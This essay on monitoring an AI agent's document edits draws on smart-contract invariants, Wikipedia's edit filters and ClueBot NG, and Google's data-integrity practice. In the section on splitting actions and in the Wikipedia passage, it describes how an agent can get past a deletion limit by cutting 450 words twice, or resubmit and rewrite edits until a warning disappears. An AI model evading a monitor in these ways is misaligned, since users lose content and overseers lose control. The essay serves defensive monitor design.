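Trace2Inv produced about 12 rules per contract. The researchers compared it with InvCon+, a successor to a tool built on Daikon. Daikon is a program that records the values of variables during a run and reports which conditions, from a long list of candidates, were true every time. InvCon+ produced rules for only 11 of the 42 contracts involved in the thefts, but an average of 2,054 for each. Applied together, these rules blocked 73.55% of legitimate transactions and would have prevented three of the 27 thefts.

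The individual rules need not have been bad. Suppose each one wrongly blocks a legitimate transaction with probability q, independently of the others. Then

1 − (1 − q)²⁰⁵⁴ = 0.7355

which gives q ≈ 0.065%, or one mistake in about 1,500 transactions. Twelve rules with that error rate would block fewer than 1% of legitimate transactions. Real rules overlap, so the calculation is only a rough guide, but it explains why a developer shouldn't switch on every condition that a tool happens to find. A report has thousands of such conditions, such as "section 3 has always been longer than section 4", and most of them are accidents.

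Learned rules are also less suited to agents than to smart contracts. A smart contract performs the same few operations thousands of times, so its past transactions are a fair guide to later ones. But a user may ask an agent to tighten a section one day and restructure the whole report the next, and no earlier edit would show what a normal restructuring looks like.

### Getting around a rule by splitting the action

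Chen and colleagues assumed that attackers would know a smart contract's rules, because anyone can read them in its code. The rule limiting the computing allowance tied for the most thefts blocked, but an attacker could evade it in 17 of 18 cases by passing a smaller allowance to the contract. A developer who counted only blocked attacks would have picked one of the weakest rules. The rule that only a person's account may call the contract could not be evaded in any of the 15 cases, though the researchers warned that a planned Ethereum upgrade would probably make it useless.

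A more useful property of the limit on withdrawals was that legitimate users could work around it, while most attackers could not. In all ten of the blocked legitimate transactions that the researchers examined, the user could have got the money by making several smaller withdrawals. Most attackers needed to move a very large sum at once, often with a flash loan, which the borrower has to repay within the same transaction.

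With documents, splitting a deletion into smaller ones helps legitimate users and destructive agents equally. If a monitor rejects a deletion of 900 words and its message mentions a limit of 500, the agent can delete 450 words twice, and the same text is lost. The agent may do this without intending to evade the rule, because splitting the deletion is a sensible response to such a message. A limit on total deletions per session would count both cuts.

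### Rules written after the damage

In *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals*, Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues (2026) wrote the rules by hand. For each past attack on an Ethereum contract, two researchers independently spent up to eight hours looking for a condition that would have stopped it, using published accounts of the attack. They then added the condition to the contract and replayed the attack. All 28 conditions in the final set blocked their attacks.

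That score was perfect because the set contains only attacks for which the researchers had found a working condition. They failed to find one for another 25 attacks, which they attributed to the time limit and their limited knowledge of the contracts. They therefore succeeded on 28 of 53 attacks, or 53%, even though they knew exactly what had gone wrong. A developer writing invariants for an agent doesn't have that knowledge, because the invariants have to be written before any damage occurs.

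One of the 28 shows how good an exact condition can be. In 2018, a token called BeautyChain had a routine that paid the same amount to several people. It multiplied the amount by the number of recipients and checked that the sender could afford the total. An attacker asked it to pay 2²⁵⁵ units to each of two recipients. The total is 2²⁵⁶, one more than the largest number the program could hold, so the result wrapped around to zero and the sender could "afford" it. The reported loss was about $900 million. The missing condition was

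amount ≤ (2²⁵⁶ − 1) / number of recipients

When the researchers replayed the contract's earlier transactions, adding this condition changed none of the 43,951 they could reproduce, because no legitimate payment comes close to the limit.

A replay of 108,637 earlier transactions across all the contracts gave the same result as before for 98.3% of them, but BeautyChain and one other busy contract account for 93% of the transactions replayed. Of the 22 contracts with any history to replay, 12 were unaffected, but in some of the others the new condition blocked most of the normal traffic. The condition for Yearn, an investment service, let only the project's governing account call a certain routine. An automated account had been calling that routine on a schedule, and the condition changed the result of 88 of 93 past transactions. For the Inverse Finance contract, a 10% limit on price deviations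 changed the result of 41 of 49 past transactions.

The researchers attribute 969 of the 1,526 changed transactions to overly strict conditions. They classify most of the rest as earlier attacks, rescues by friendly hackers, or misuse. The misuse includes 466 transactions on one exchange, where ordinary traders made deals that its designers had not intended to allow. Those traders would presumably have considered the blocks false alarms.

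Three automatic tools, including InvCon+, recovered only two of the 28 conditions. This count may understate the tools' usefulness, because the researchers looked only for the same condition in each tool's output, and a different one might also have stopped the attack. Many of the limits that Trace2Inv learned would have stopped attacks.

A developer can apply the replay method to agents by running each new invariant on recorded edits that users have already accepted. The developer should break down the results by kind of request, because a check that passes 98% of all edits could still block nearly every edit that merges two sections, if such edits are rare.

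### Filters and bots on Wikipedia

Wikipedia is the closest precedent for monitoring edits to text, because almost anyone can change an article and nobody has a correct version to compare it with. According to *You Shall Not Publish* (Vaseva and Müller-Birn, 2020), edit filters act before Wikipedia stores an edit and bots act afterwards.

An edit filter is a fixed rule that a volunteer writes. Typical rules detect a new user blanking an article or removing its references. They resemble a minimum content ratio and a check that old citations remain. A filter can log the edit, tag it for other editors, warn the person trying to save it, or refuse it. Volunteers can therefore see what a new rule catches before they let it block edits.

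Vaseva's thesis *You shall not publish* (2019) found that Wikipedia introduced filters to deal with obvious but persistent vandalism. Refusing those edits at once leaves people more time to judge the less obvious ones. Vaseva also asks why fixed rules remain popular when machine learning is available. One reason to keep fixed rules in an editing monitor is that a person can see exactly why a rule fired and correct the rule.

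Filters need steady maintenance. Wikipedia's edit filter noticeboard (2024) listed 322 enabled filters and 46 stale ones that had caught nothing in 30 days. Filters share a limit of 2,000 conditions, of which about 985 were in use, so a useless filter takes up room that another could need. Volunteers keep the details of some filters private. Anyone whose edit a filter wrongly stops can report it on a separate page.

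ClueBot NG, a bot that undoes vandalism after it appears, scores each edit with a neural network. Its developers first set the share of good edits it could wrongly undo, and that limit determined how much vandalism it caught. On Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* page (2010), one developer put the false-alarm rate at 0.25%, or 25 of every 10,000 good edits, and said this was generally considered acceptable for removing over half of all vandalism. The developer added that most of the wrongly undone edits were poor in some way, which would make the harm smaller, but gave no measurements. A user in the same discussion had just found two good-faith edits that the bot had reversed.

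Fixing the false-alarm rate first is also practical for agents, because the developer can calibrate the monitor on legitimate edits. Ray's method, described earlier, fixes the miss rate and needs at least 399 known destructive edits to guarantee a rate of 0.25%. Guaranteeing the same rate for false alarms takes 399 legitimate edits, which a busy agent might produce in a few days. The developer then sets the threshold so that the monitor flags at most one in 400 similar legitimate edits. This gives no guarantee about misses, and ClueBot NG's figures imply that the bot left up to half of all vandalism to the filters and to people.

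Some checks that work on Wikipedia would work less well on agents. Vandalism is often recognizable from its text, and many vandals use new accounts, so an account's history is good evidence. An agent makes its good and bad edits from the same account and in the same fluent prose, so these signals would help less. Wikipedia also gets the same abuse from many strangers, so a single rule can catch it thousands of times, but a rule written for one user's agent may never catch anything because the agent may not repeat the mistake that prompted it.

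A warning on Wikipedia makes a person stop and decide whether to save the edit, but an agent can resubmit its edit at once or rewrite it until the warning goes away. Wikipedia's appeals page relies on people who know their edit was right and care enough to complain. If agents could appeal, they might contest every refusal or none, so the user should keep the right to overrule the monitor.

### Google's checks on stored data

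Wikipedia can tolerate a bot that misses half the vandalism because it keeps old versions of its articles. Google has had to build its own way to recover data for products such as Gmail and Drive. *Data Integrity*, a chapter in Google's book on Site Reliability Engineering, describes three layers of protection: delayed deletion, backups, and programs called validators that search stored data for damage.

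A validator reads data after users and programs have changed it, so it cannot block an edit, but it can run checks that would take too long during one. Google Drive's validators, for example, check that the contents of files match the listings in folders. Gmail's validators run daily, and each has found real damage. They use a significant part of Gmail's computing resources and make the service less responsive for users, so Gmail's engineers can limit how fast they run. The engineers also split the largest validator into 10 to 14 parts and run one part each day.

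Google found that engineers give up on validation when the invariants are so strict that simple, correct changes violate them, but that invariants that are too loose let damage reach users. It advises engineers to "only validate invariants that cause devastation to users". Google runs the checks for the worst problems every day and more rigorous ones less often. Google Drive's developers also made their validators repair mismatches between files and folders, which in 2013 let them handle a potential emergency as a routine bug.

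The chapter's main example is a program that Google Music began using in February 2012 to speed up erasing songs from its servers after users deleted them. Because of a timing error, the program sometimes used outdated information and removed songs that users still wanted. Its first run removed the songs' descriptions. Engineers noticed nothing wrong, so they let the next stage remove the audio.

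Nobody noticed until a month later, when a user reported that some tracks were being skipped. By then the program had wrongly removed about 600,000 references to audio files, affecting 21,000 users. Google had 436,223 of the tracks on tape, and restoring them took about seven days and more than 5,000 tapes. The program had deleted the other 161,000 or so before anyone backed them up. Most of these came from Google's own store, which still had copies, but some users had to upload their own recordings again.

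After this, Google improved its alerts for runaway deletion. The chapter recommends adding up deletions across all users and raising an alarm when the total is extremely high, for example ten times its usual 95th percentile. An alarm for each user would be less useful, because individuals' deletions vary so much. A company with many agents could set up the same alarm, but it would do little for a person with one agent, because that agent's deletions vary with every request.

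Slow losses are harder to detect than sudden ones. The chapter contrasts a drop from a million rows to ten in one minute with a program that deletes ten rows a minute for weeks. In two weeks, that program would delete about 200,000 rows without any single step looking unusual. When Google studied 19 of its own data recoveries, the hardest cases involved small-scale damage discovered weeks or months after the faulty software went into use.

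For that reason, Google keeps deleted data for a while before destroying it. Common delays are 15, 30, 45 or 60 days, and most problems are noticed within 60 days. Railway's delay of 48 hours would be long enough to catch a missing database, which people notice immediately, but not a missing section in a report that nobody opens until the end of the quarter.

Version history doesn't always provide this protection. Google found it useful for undoing some kinds of corruption but not most deletions, because some systems delete an item's earlier versions along with the item. Git's history was similarly lost in the Windows incident, when the folder containing it was wiped. Keeping several synchronised copies doesn't help either, since a deletion quickly spreads to all of them.

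Developers working on deletion code in unfamiliar systems caused Google's worst sudden data losses, especially when the code processed data in bulk. An agent is often in that position, because it may start a session knowing only what it has just read about the project. To prevent such losses, Google builds a delay before permanent deletion into the storage system, so that new code can't easily bypass it. A scheme that relies on the agent to move files to a trash folder doesn't protect files that the agent deletes with its own script.

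A backup also has to work when someone needs it. Google tests recovery continuously and automatically, because a backup can be empty or incomplete without anyone knowing. When Gmail lost a significant amount of user data in 2011, Google's engineers had rehearsed a large restore from tape, so they could estimate how long it would take. They recovered more than 99% of the data within that time. A developer can rehearse on a smaller scale by regularly deleting a section from a test document and restoring it with the monitor's tools.

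Daily validation would be slow for a busy agent. Gmail's developers are content to learn of damage within 24 hours, but an agent that makes 200 edits a day will make about 100 more, on average, before a daily check finds a bad one. Some of those edits will build on the damaged text, and restoring the old version would discard the good edits too. If the user asks the agent to repair the damage instead, the repair has to pass the same checks as any other edit, because it can also destroy content.
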